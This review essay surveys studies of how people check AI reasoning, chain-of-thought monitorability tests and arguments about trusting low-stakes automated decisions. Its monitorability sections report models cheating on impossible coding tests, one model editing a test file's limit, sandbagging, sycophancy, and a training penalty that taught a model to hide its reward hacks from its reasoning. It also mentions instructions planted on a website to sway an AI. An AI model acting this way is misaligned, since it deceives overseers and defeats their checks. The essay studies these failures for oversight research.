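*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) measured accuracy and reports three studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the existing display, which listed the agent's steps along with summaries, people missed small errors that had large effects. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Faster checking is useful, but the extra confidence could lead people to stop checking too soon.

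### What could explain the split

Time limits can't explain why some studies found a benefit and others didn't. OpenAI's reviewers had 45 seconds per solution, but Zhou's students had no limit and still misjudged about a quarter of the plain-text solutions. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the full-reasoning group solved fewer problems than the answer-only group, even though its sessions averaged 51 minutes against 43.

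Readers' patience may matter more than how much time they have. About 10% of the full-reasoning group described the text as a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) studies how response length affects people's ability to find errors, but longer responses also took more time to read, so the experiment could not separate the effect of length from that of reading time. An experiment would have to vary the time limit and the length independently to show how much each matters.

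The reader's ability to solve the problem explains more. Before seeing the AI's answer to a problem, Palod's participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve it. The table shows how often they then correctly judged the AI's answer.

| What readers saw | Knew the solution | Might work it out | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
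| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with no justification, while those who did not know it generally did better with one. The 19 mathematically able students in an earlier experiment also gained nothing from justifications. Some of these groups are tiny, however. For example, 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give the 61.5% figure. Palod and colleagues also relied on people to report whether they knew the solution, and even those who said they did misjudged a fifth of the answers they saw without a justification.

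Readers' ability to solve the problems themselves doesn't fully explain these results. Undergraduates can solve school arithmetic, yet Zhou's displays seem to have helped them find errors. The two LSAT experiments gave opposite results even though both groups of readers found the problems hard.

Training for legibility is also unlikely to explain why those two experiments had different results, because the summaries that did not help and the explanations that did both came from OpenAI's GPT-5. None of the studies in this section used a model trained in the way Kirchner and colleagues proposed. Such training may still make reasoning easier to check, as it did for OpenAI's reviewers.

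The content of the text is a more likely explanation. Cohen and colleagues had the model write one or two sentences about how each answer option related to the argument in the question, so a student who doubted the chosen answer could read about the alternatives. A summary of the reasoning mainly describes how the model reached one answer. Palod's two-sided explanation also gave readers a reason to doubt the answer, and readers who saw it accepted wrong answers least often, though by a small margin.

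This explanation has a weak point too, because the study guide had explanations for every option. Those explanations helped much less than the model's, so if students saw all of them, covering the alternatives can't be enough. The two LSAT experiments also differed in their problems, their participants and whether people could chat with the model. A better test would show similar readers the same problems and the same wrong answers, and vary only whether the text discusses the alternatives.

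Two-sided explanations can also lead people to reject right answers, because a model required to generate a case against every answer will sometimes generate a persuasive case against a right one. In Palod's study, people accepted 67.7% of right answers after reading both sides, compared with 75.0% after reading the full reasoning. Two-sided explanations may still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. For a low-stakes answer, the extra reading and needless rejections may outweigh the errors prevented.

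### Persuasion and useful evidence

A common explanation for the harm is that fluent text persuades people. Readers may treat processing fluency, psychologists' term for how easily people take something in, as a sign that a text is true or that they have understood it. That ease is a poor guide because a model can also write fluent reasoning for a wrong answer.

Fernandes and colleagues tested a version of this idea. People who saw any reasoning found the interaction more interesting and exciting than those who saw only answers, with average ratings of about 1.3 and 0.7 on a scale from −3 to 3. The more people enjoyed the interaction, the more they overestimated their scores. Trust did not predict overestimation once the researchers controlled for enjoyment, which they take as support for the fluency account.

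The paper's own results limit how much fluency can explain. By the paper's estimates, the path through enjoyment accounts for only about a fifth of the extra overestimation in the full-reasoning group. The two groups guessed almost the same score, 7.91 with full reasoning and 7.92 with answers only, so the full-reasoning group overestimated more because it solved fewer problems. The link with enjoyment is also a correlation, and people may have enjoyed the session more because they thought they had done well.

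Palod's study gives more direct evidence of persuasion. After each problem, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct. Since half the answers were wrong, that is little better than guessing. In the studies by Park and Sun, confident wording changed what readers did without adding any evidence, which also fits this explanation.

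If reasoning only made answers more persuasive, it should raise acceptance of wrong answers about as much as right ones. Full reasoning did not do that in Palod's study, and in Cohen's LSAT study the model's explanations made students more likely to overturn wrong answers. Park's readers also trusted the model less when its reasoning contained a contradiction or something made up. So people respond to some of the content of the reasoning as well as to how it sounds.

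The best argument for showing reasoning is that it gives readers evidence that the answer alone does not. Someone who can't solve a problem has nothing to examine in a bare answer of 75, but may spot a false fact, a contradiction or a misplaced number in the working. Even confusing reasoning can be useful as a warning. When Palod's participants found the full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. Palod and colleagues reasonably warn against reading this as a sign of good explanations, but it does suggest that the raw text contained signs of problems.

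An explanation written afterwards to support an answer can leave out the false starts and doubts that might have made a reader more careful. Participants rated these one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the full reasoning, but they accepted slightly more wrong answers after reading the explanations.

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that interfaces should ask readers for their own reasoning before showing the model's. About 21% of participants who saw full reasoning and 29% of those who saw summaries described already working this way, forming their own answer first and then comparing it with the model's. The researchers do not report whether these people scored higher.

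Cohen's experiment with 27 students is a reason for caution. The students all had to answer before seeing any help, and the explanations still raised only their confidence. But the experiment used visual puzzles, and words may be a poor guide to a pattern of shapes. On verbal problems, a reader who has already chosen a different answer has a specific disagreement to investigate, and may notice an omission they would otherwise miss.

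## Tests of whether written reasoning shows what decided the output

A reader can accept a valid proof regardless of how the model found it, but most recommendations come without one. A manager who reads a case for a supplier may want to know whether the model looked at the delivery records or followed an instruction planted on the supplier's website. A programmer may want to know whether a model changed a test because the test was wrong or because the program kept failing it. The written reasoning can answer these questions only if it reflects what the model did.

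Since nobody can measure faithfulness directly, researchers mostly test monitorability, which is whether a reader of the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI prefers this to faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may use 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is then not completely faithful, but a reader who also knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. Monitorability fails if the relevant information is missing from the text or written in a form the reader can't understand.

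### Three ways to test the reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduces 13 tests. In each, one model works on a task and a second model, the monitor, tries to detect something about how the first model did the task.

Some tests change the prompt. Researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model chooses B much more often with the hint, the hint is influencing it, and the monitor should find evidence of that influence in the reasoning.

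Other tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. Experts list those ways, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In the age problem, the obvious method is to find Shawna's age, 9, first. But a model could also work out that the father is 3 × 5 = 15 times as old as Aliya and multiply 15 by 3. If the experts forgot that method, the test would wrongly count reasoning that used it as unmonitorable.

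The remaining tests use tasks whose outcome shows how the model behaved. For example, a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests within a length or time limit that is meant to be impossible to meet. If the program passes anyway, the researchers conclude that the model cheated, and the monitor should find signs of this in the reasoning.

OpenAI's main score multiplies the share of real cases a monitor detects by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and random guessing gives 0.25.

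Hint tests generally can't show whether the hint caused a particular answer, which matters to anyone with only one answer to check. Suppose a model chooses B 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it. Researchers can infer that the hint caused at least half of the B answers given with it ((60 − 30)/60), but they can't tell which ones because they can't see what the same response would have been without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the formal point that the usual data cannot generally identify the individual outcomes that a changed prompt caused. OpenAI's scoring therefore gives the monitor full marks for detection if it reports the hint's influence in at least half of these B answers, whichever ones they are. A high score shows that the reasoning is informative on average, but not that the monitor was right about a particular answer.

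### What the monitors could detect

OpenAI found that monitors did much better in almost every setting when they read the reasoning than when they had only the model's actions and final outputs. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, similarly found that GPT-4o was much better at catching a coding agent's cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning. METR's tests with hidden side tasks also suggest that access to the reasoning helps monitors.

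Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computing and is slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

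The reasoning was more informative about some behaviors than others. Monitorability was very low on a test of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user. This is discouraging for everyday advice, where a reader may want to know whether the model is just agreeing with them.

Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had meaningfully used the hint, helped monitors further. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought the model wrote before replying, not from the reply itself. OpenAI concludes that models are not forthcoming in their answers to users. A customer who sees only the reply can therefore expect to learn less by asking the model why it chose an answer.

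OpenAI also checked two of its large reinforcement-learning runs and found that training had not noticeably reduced monitorability. But the documentation for its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, so writing more did not make up the difference. OpenAI says the result underlines the need for ways to audit models without relying on the chain of thought. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) also describes preparing for a time when the company can no longer monitor its models this way.

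### Few usable questions and some possible "impossible" tasks

The scores also depend on which questions the researchers keep. If a hint raises the share of B answers from 30% to 31%, a monitor can get full marks for detection by reporting the hint in one of every 31 B answers. Guan and colleagues therefore added a filter when they released most of the tests in April 2026. They collect 30 responses with the hint and 30 without it, use 60% of each set to decide whether the hint's effect is unlikely to be due to chance, and score the monitor on the rest. Using the same responses for both steps would favour questions on which the effect looked large by chance.

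The filter overturned one of OpenAI's earlier results. On a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run. With the filter, fewer than 10% of the questions remained usable after about step 600, which is too few for OpenAI to report a score. The model was hardly sandbagging by then, so the old method had penalised the monitor for missing sandbagging that mostly wasn't happening.

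In August 2026, outside researchers published a critique of the tests after rerunning some of them. They ran the hint test on three DeepSeek models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and repeated the filtering 100 times with resampled responses. The table gives the range across the three models.

| Questions | Total | Never passed the filter | Always passed | Average share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
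| AIME (competition mathematics) | 90 | 54–62 | 7–15 | 19–24% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 445 | 252–289 | 24–31 | 16–17% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 500 | 437–461 | 2–6 | 3–5% |

On MATH, too few questions passed the filter for OpenAI to report a score, partly because the filter uses only 18 responses with the hint and 18 without. With so few responses, even a hint that doubles the share of B answers from 30% to 60% would pass only about half the time. More responses would help, but not on questions where the hint has no effect. These DeepSeek models are also fairly small, and others may respond more strongly to hints.

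Each model has its own set of usable questions, so comparisons between models are unreliable. The tests with known solution paths have a similar problem, because they count only questions that the model answers correctly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the released tests to Beam and finds that it matches GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size, on the known-path tasks, but the two models' scores may be based on different questions.

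According to the critique, the impossible coding tasks have a more basic fault. OpenAI sets each length limit by dividing the length of a reference solution by a random number, usually between 5 and 15. This reliably makes the task impossible only if the reference solution is already about as short as possible. In one case, the reference solution was 1,317 characters long and the limit was 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a valid solution in 93 characters.

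In another task, the limit was 20 characters. The model decided this must be a mistake, changed the limit in the test file to 2,000, and wrote a program that worked. The critics lean towards calling this cheating but don't think it is a clear case, because the model couldn't ask what the user wanted.

OpenAI's method counts both solutions as cheating because both pass all the tests. In one version of the task, with a strict time limit and an instruction not to modify the tests, the model passed in 14 of 125 attempts. All 14 programs were genuine solutions, so a monitor that correctly found no cheating would have been marked wrong on all 14. In the two versions with length limits, counting only unjustified cheating raised the monitor's score by about 17 percentage points. The critics rebuilt these tasks from OpenAI's instructions and tested only one model, and one critic sorted the solutions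 by hand. The size of the error in OpenAI's own results is therefore unknown.

The critics argue that only tests with detectable outcomes show whether monitors can catch harmful behaviour. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch misconduct. But the hint tests are more relevant to someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation, because an instruction planted on a supplier's website, like a hint, changes the model's input and may sway its answer.

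Poorly designed tests can also make monitoring look easier than it is. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails* reports that having a current model read the reasoning is often enough to do well on existing benchmarks. It proposes five harder tasks, including predicting when a model will stop reasoning.

### Correct steps before wrong answers

The tests so far examine whether the reasoning reveals an influence or a shortcut. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its steps being right. They used questions that rules can split into smaller ones, so that a program could check each step. They then trained small models on examples that all ended with the right answer, some with correct steps and others with wrong ones.

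The trained models' correct steps led to correct answers on only 28% of the test problems. Training on wrong steps did not necessarily make the answers less accurate. The second result is better evidence that the models were not relying on what the steps meant, because a model can rely on correct steps and still make a mistake at the end.

The 28% figure is an average over sets of questions with very different results, so a different mix of questions would have changed it. An earlier version of the paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), gives results for two models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. About 5% of samples had correct steps and a wrong answer on questions about very simple stories, compared with more than 93% on a set based on real search queries.

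Correct steps therefore don't guarantee a correct answer. The answer also has to follow from them, which is often easy to check. If the working gives 45 and the model answers 36, a reader can reject the answer without knowing anything about the model's internals. The 28% is not an estimate of how often an answer is right when a reader has checked that it follows from correct steps.

Bhambri's study is good evidence that text can look like reasoning without functioning as reasoning, but it doesn't show how often this happens in the best current systems, or that the reasoning of large models has no effect on their answers. Its models learned to imitate examples, including some with wrong steps, whereas reasoning models learn from rewards for right answers and need the text as working memory on long problems.

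### The penalty that taught a model to hide shortcuts

Written reasoning can become less informative if developers reward or punish what it contains. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking (taking shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the report at length.

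| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number that the model discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

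Training could teach a model to use shortcuts without mentioning them. Suppose passing a test earns 1 point, and the model loses 2 points if its reasoning reveals a shortcut. On a problem the model can't solve, an honest attempt scores 0, a shortcut it reveals scores −1 and a shortcut it doesn't mention scores 1. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so the model can learn to leave out the shortcut without planning to deceive anyone.

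Google's evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. But in a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the decline was probably caused by the penalty on the reasoning rather than by reinforcement learning in general. The reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks at the end, so it remained worth reading.

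Dragan and Popa cite the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Guan and colleagues say OpenAI also aims to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought. The advice to avoid such pressure applies to rewards for attractive reasoning as well as penalties for bad behaviour. If a grader rewards confident, orderly text, a model can score higher by leaving out its doubts and false starts.

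Developers don't always leave the reasoning out of grading. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a report that Anthropic published in August 2026, says the company had exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot". Leaving the reasoning out may not be enough, either. OpenAI points out that a model may learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in poorly rewarded answers, even if no grader reads them.

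### Grading a separate justification

This advice seems to conflict with training for legibility, because the solutions that Kirchner and colleagues rewarded were also the model's written reasoning. Their verifier was trained on misleading solutions, so style alone was less likely to earn a high score from it than from a grader that simply rewards tidy text. But the model could still have scored higher by omitting anything that counted against it.

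Developers could avoid the conflict by leaving the chain of thought ungraded and rewarding only a separate justification, written for the reader, for being clear and easy to check. Kim and Lee's translator works this way, and its rewards can't change how their solver reasons because the solver is fixed. If a single model wrote both texts, habits learned in the justification could spread to the reasoning.

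Bhambri and colleagues recommend a similar separation for a different reason. They also trained models on long chains of thought from DeepSeek's R1, on summaries of them and on explanations written afterwards. The full chains of thought produced the most accurate models, but 100 participants rated them the least interpretable, at 3.39 out of 5, and rated the mental effort they required at 4.59 out of 5. The best text for training a model may therefore be poorly suited to showing users. These ratings don't show whether users can find errors, though.

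A separate justification has to be judged on its own merits, because it doesn't record how the model reached the answer. A justification for a supplier recommendation could be clear and accurate but omit the planted instruction that decided the choice. Only someone who can read the raw chain of thought, which the largest AI companies withhold from customers, would have a chance of finding that instruction there.

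## Arguments over accepting low-stakes outputs on a checked justification

Suppose a rail company uses a model to decide refund requests for late trains. The model refuses a passenger's $40 request because the train arrived 25 minutes late and refunds start at 30. A smaller model checks this justification against the arrival record and accepts it. The refusal is low-stakes because $40 is a small loss and the company can still pay later if the refusal was wrong. Whether the company should send the refusal depends on two separate claims.

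The justification may give the company good reason to believe that it owes no refund. Acting on it may also be legitimate towards the passenger, meaning that the company has the right to make this decision and makes it in an acceptable way. Either can be true without the other. A fellow traveller who timed the train may be just as sure that no refund is due, but has no right to refuse the claim. A clerk with that right may follow a fair procedure and still misread the record. For many low-stakes outputs, such as 45 as the answer to the age problem, only good reason for belief matters, because accepting the answer affects nobody else.

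### The written opinion

Kirchner and colleagues compare a legible justification to a court's written opinion, which helps the public trust the judicial system. By the same reasoning, a company that can trace a refusal from the rule to the arrival record to the result has enough grounds to accept it. This argument is most convincing when the justification includes everything relevant, as in school arithmetic.

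However, passing a check is good evidence only if a wrong answer would probably have failed. Better models may not make wrong answers easier to catch, since Zhu and colleagues found that the more accurate models often gave justifications that exposed errors less well. A defender of the court comparison can respond by measuring how often the checker accepts wrong answers. That is sensible, but it means the justification is only as good as the checker's track record.

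The comparison also leaves out much of what supports a ruling. A judge normally hears both sides before writing the opinion, and the loser can usually appeal. A model's justification is closer to what researchers call consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, judges did worse with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer half the time than with two models arguing for opposing answers. Few companies would order a model to defend wrong answers, so these experiments may exaggerate the risk. But the passenger in the refund case has had no chance to say that the arrival record is wrong, and a clearer justification would not change that.

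### The track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. They had good reason to believe in it because it worked. Reliabilist philosophers hold more generally that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) applies this idea to algorithms. On this account, someone is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. If the rail company's model has decided 10,000 claims and got 99% of them right, that record may be a better reason to believe its next decision than three clear sentences about a delay.

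Durán asks for more than a good record. A reliable system, in this account, tends to get things right across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones. The evidence for its reliability comes from technical tests, the expert knowledge that went into it, and other people's attempts to criticise and replicate its results.

Durán's main example is a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. On about 1,850 ID photos, it scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a system separates two groups. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found some real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that these results still give nobody a reason to believe a particular person is a criminal. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions that a photo does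 not show, and researchers can raise a network's accuracy through their choice of data and settings.

A good record in one place may also not carry over to another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinician's best diagnosis. The refund model could have a similar problem if its record came from lines where sensors log arrivals and it was then used on lines where staff type in the times.

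Medicine offers the best case for valuing accuracy over explanation. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar describes a choice between a treatment with a proper explanation and one that demonstrably works better although nobody knows why. Most patients would take the second. Some writers even call a preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", because it may reduce accuracy and therefore lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This matters because an accurate system doesn't help anyone if doctors won't use it. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even an explanation that only approximates a system's reasoning can make a team of clinician and AI more accurate. Blackman reviews arguments on both sides and finds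 a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

Lazar accepts the intuition about the treatment but denies that it carries over to most other decisions. Doctors can test treatments in randomised trials, patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. The rail company keeps $40 whenever it refuses a claim, and it won't know how many refusals were wrong unless somebody investigates them.

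A track record also can't show which of the next hundred decisions is wrong, but a justification sometimes can. If the model refuses a claim while giving the delay as 35 minutes, a checker can catch the mistake without statistics. The two kinds of evidence therefore work best together, and the justification matters most on new kinds of task, where there is no record yet.

### Someone to answer for the decision

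Neither a sound justification nor a good record gives the passenger any way to object. Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need to be able to stand up for themselves in institutions that have power over them and that they cannot avoid. They need to have a say in the rules, to know the rules well enough to plan around them, and to have a way to get mistakes corrected. Vredenburgh calls this informed self-advocacy and derives from it a right to be told the relevant rules and the main reasons for them.

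Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the rules behind a calculation matter. It sent debt notices to welfare recipients whose income had supposedly been too high in some fortnight. It estimated that income by spreading a person's yearly earnings evenly across the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six appeared to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had rightly claimed benefits. A notice could have set out this calculation clearly and correctly, and a checker that looked only at the working would have accepted it. A seasonal worker would have seen at once that the averaging was wrong. Vredenburgh reports that once campaigners publicised the general method, people could correct mistaken debts without a detailed account of their own case.

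Vredenburgh notes that an explanation of why the state denied someone's benefits cannot overturn the decision without an appeals process, and that an appeals process does not help people who can't tell whether they should appeal. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" that they did not understand. They used to be able to call a caseworker to find out which signature was missing, but "now they don't have anyone to call," a state senator said. Vredenburgh therefore wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates as well.

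Lazar reaches a similar conclusion by considering what makes power legitimate. Those who hold power must follow public rules, and others must be able to challenge their decisions and hold them to account. They also need authority, which usually comes from the community. A justification shows at most that a decision was good, not how it was made or whether the decider had any right to make it. Lazar thinks those in power owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, which needs to be able to tell whether they are using it properly.

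Neither account requires a full explanation of every refund. Vredenburgh says that the right to explanation does not apply when the stakes are low. Lazar says that explaining the system as a whole can be enough, depending on the stakes of each decision and how feasible it is to explain each one. He also does not require access to private thoughts. Human officials can explain a decision by showing which procedure they followed and what evidence they used, and a company can do the same for a model whose chain of thought is hidden or unfaithful.

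Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) make the most direct challenge in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a short notice from the research group with which both are affiliated, summarises their view that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The passenger may care much more about getting the $40 than about learning how the model works. Procedures can also fail to reassure people. In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) surveyed people about hypothetical business decisions and found that notices and impact statements did not generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. However, the survey measured perceptions, and people can be wrong about whether a procedure is fair.

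Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are right, the passenger can still have a claim to contest the refusal, and a justification can help by showing that the dispute is over whether the train was 25 minutes late and not, say, over an invalid ticket. This only works if the company stands by the stated reason. If the passenger proves that the train was 40 minutes late and the company then refuses on another ground, the justification did not help the passenger know what to contest. A company can prevent this by promising to reverse any decision whose stated reason turns out to be false. The passenger could then use the justification to overturn the refusal, even if it did not describe how the model reached its answer.

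### Many small errors

The discussion so far treats the refund as a single decision. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defines low stakes over a series of decisions. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. A single error is tolerable because the damage is small and training can correct the behaviour that caused it before it does much more damage.

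The formal version uses three quantities. Let T be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any one decision can change the outcome, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system can learn from a mistake. The goal is for the system's total result to fall short of an ideal, aligned system's by at most an amount proportional to:

ρk√T

Because of the square root, four times as many decisions should only double the shortfall, so the average shortfall per decision halves. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it. For the refund model, ρ is $40. If the company retrains it after every 50,000 decisions, ρk is $2 million. Retraining after every 1,000 would reduce that to $40,000, although each error would be just as bad.

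Christiano proposed this as a simplified problem for alignment research, not as a test for businesses. The argument for it depends on training the system on a good measure of whether its decisions were right. If nobody finds out which refusals were wrong, retraining won't fix them. Christiano also warns that a world in which every decision is low-stakes could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

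The number of decisions is therefore a reason against judging outputs one at a time. If the rail company decides a million claims a year and wrongly refuses 5% of them, 50,000 passengers lose a total of $2 million. Lazar makes the related point that many modest effects can add up to great power when one organisation controls them all. The head of the company behind COMPAS, a program that informs American bail decisions, could affect cases in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to change its definition of fairness.

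The harm can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. Every application involved a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Missing out on one such job may be a minor setback, but being rejected by every employer that uses similar tests is a serious harm.

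The best answer to this objection is that benefits add up too. If clerks would have wrongly refused 8% of the claims, the model spares 30,000 passengers a year from a wrongful refusal. Its errors may also be easier to find and fix than those of a hundred clerks who each make different mistakes. But a lower total doesn't help a passenger whose claims the model always gets wrong, perhaps because their station's clock is ten minutes slow. Scale is more a reason to look for patterns across decisions, and to ask who bears the errors, than to have a person read each decision.

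### When human review pays for itself

A simple rule compares the cost of a review with the loss it can be expected to prevent. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error and c the cost of a review. Review pays when:

e × d × L > c

The numbers from here on are illustrative. Suppose a model chooses suppliers for small orders, and 5% of the choices that pass its checker are wrong. A reviewer would catch 60% of those errors, and each review costs $50. Review then saves money on average if an error costs more than $50 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60), or about $1,670. If a more lenient checker left 14% of accepted choices wrong, the threshold would fall to about $600. A good automatic check therefore makes human review worthwhile less often.

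Reviewers also reject good choices. If they reject 10% of them and each rejection causes $20 of delay, the average cost of a review rises by $1.90 and the threshold rises to $1,730. A larger problem is that d may not stay at 60%. Zhang and colleagues model a reviewer's reliability as depending on effort, expertise and how demanding the check is, and they allow for fatigue. Someone who reviews a hundred orders a day will probably catch a smaller share of the errors than someone who reviews ten.

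The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from a case where a wrong choice costs the company $1,000. The error rate is 5% throughout.

| Assumption | Share of errors caught | Loss that a review can prevent | Average saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | $1,000 | $30 |
| Reviewer tends to miss what the checker missed | 20% | $1,000 | $10 |
| The same error would recur in 40 orders | 60% | $40,000 | $1,200 |
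| Nobody can cancel the order | 60% | $5,000 | $150 |
| The error also costs a customer $2,000 | 60% | $3,000 | $90 |

In the starting case, a $50 review is a waste of money. Correlated errors can make it more or less worthwhile. If the reviewer reads the same persuasive justification that fooled the checker, and so misses most of the same errors, the review is worth even less. The errors are still there, so the company should look for a different kind of check, such as calling the supplier's other customers. But if one false delivery record would spoil all 40 orders, reviewing the first order can save the rest, which makes the review well worth $50.

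Being able to reverse an error lowers L only if someone notices the error in time. Suppose a wrong order costs $1,000 if the company cancels it promptly and $5,000 otherwise. Skipping review is then cheaper only if the company catches at least five in six errors in time by other means. The rule is unsuitable for some irreversible harms because it averages losses over many decisions. Averaging makes sense for a company that places thousands of orders, but someone who loses their home because of an error is not compensated by the decisions that went well.

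The rule also depends on whose losses are included in L. A company that counts only its own $1,000 will skip the review, although a review would save $90 on average if the customer's $2,000 were also counted. The refund case is worse because the company gains when it wrongly refuses a claim. Even counting the passenger's $40, a $50 review would save only $1.20 on average, so reviewing every claim would make no sense. But a passenger can accept that calculation and still reasonably expect some way to challenge a wrong refusal. The rule can help a company decide where to use reviewers' time, but it can't show that people harmed by the remaining errors have no grounds for complaint.

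### Common conditions and remaining disputes

People who disagree about why an output is acceptable can still support many of the same safeguards. Decisions should be reversible, because otherwise neither retraining nor a successful appeal can repair the harm. Someone should also check a random sample of past decisions against the facts. Reliabilists need the results to know whether the system is reliable, and people who rely on justifications need them to know whether the checker of those justifications is reliable.

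Reviewing a random sample costs far less than reviewing every decision. If a fault affects 5% of refund decisions, a reviewer who recognises it 60% of the time has about a 95% chance of finding at least one example among 100 randomly chosen decisions (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). At $50 per review, the sample costs $5,000, while reviewing a million decisions would cost $50 million. The calculation assumes the reviewer's misses are independent. A larger sample won't help if the fault lies in the arrival records and the reviewer trusts those records too.

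This is one reason to give people a way to reach a person who can reverse the decision. The passenger was on the train and may know something the records don't show. Complaints can't replace sampling, since many people won't bother to dispute $40, but they can reveal faults that the company's own reviewers would miss. The first contact can be an AI system. For lower-stakes decisions about benefits, Vredenburgh would let AI systems answer questions about the rules and save human help for people who need to go through an appeal or similar process.

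A reliabilist would say that people can be justified in believing the outputs of a system that is almost always right, even if its owner keeps its rules secret. Lazar would still object if the system exercises power over people, for the same reason that citizens may overthrow a wise and benign dictator. Reliabilism is a theory of belief and need not take a side on whether that power is legitimate, so Lazar's dispute is with anyone who thinks that good results are enough to make power legitimate.

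There is also no agreement on what to count when judging the stakes. A single refund decision is minor enough that Vredenburgh's right to an explanation would presumably not apply. But together these decisions move millions of dollars and give one company a good deal of power over its passengers, which is the kind of case that worries Lazar. A $40 refund is also trivial to the company but may be a week's food to the passenger, and so far only the company has had a say in whether it counts as low-stakes.

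## Experiments on reviewing generated code

Unlike a refund decision or an answer to a maths problem, a program can be tested by running it on a chosen input and comparing the result with the expected one. A test can therefore expose a mistake even if nobody reads the code. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of, and a released program has to handle whatever arrives. Its mistakes also last, as when payment software keeps charging customers twice, and other programmers may build on a faulty function before anyone notices.

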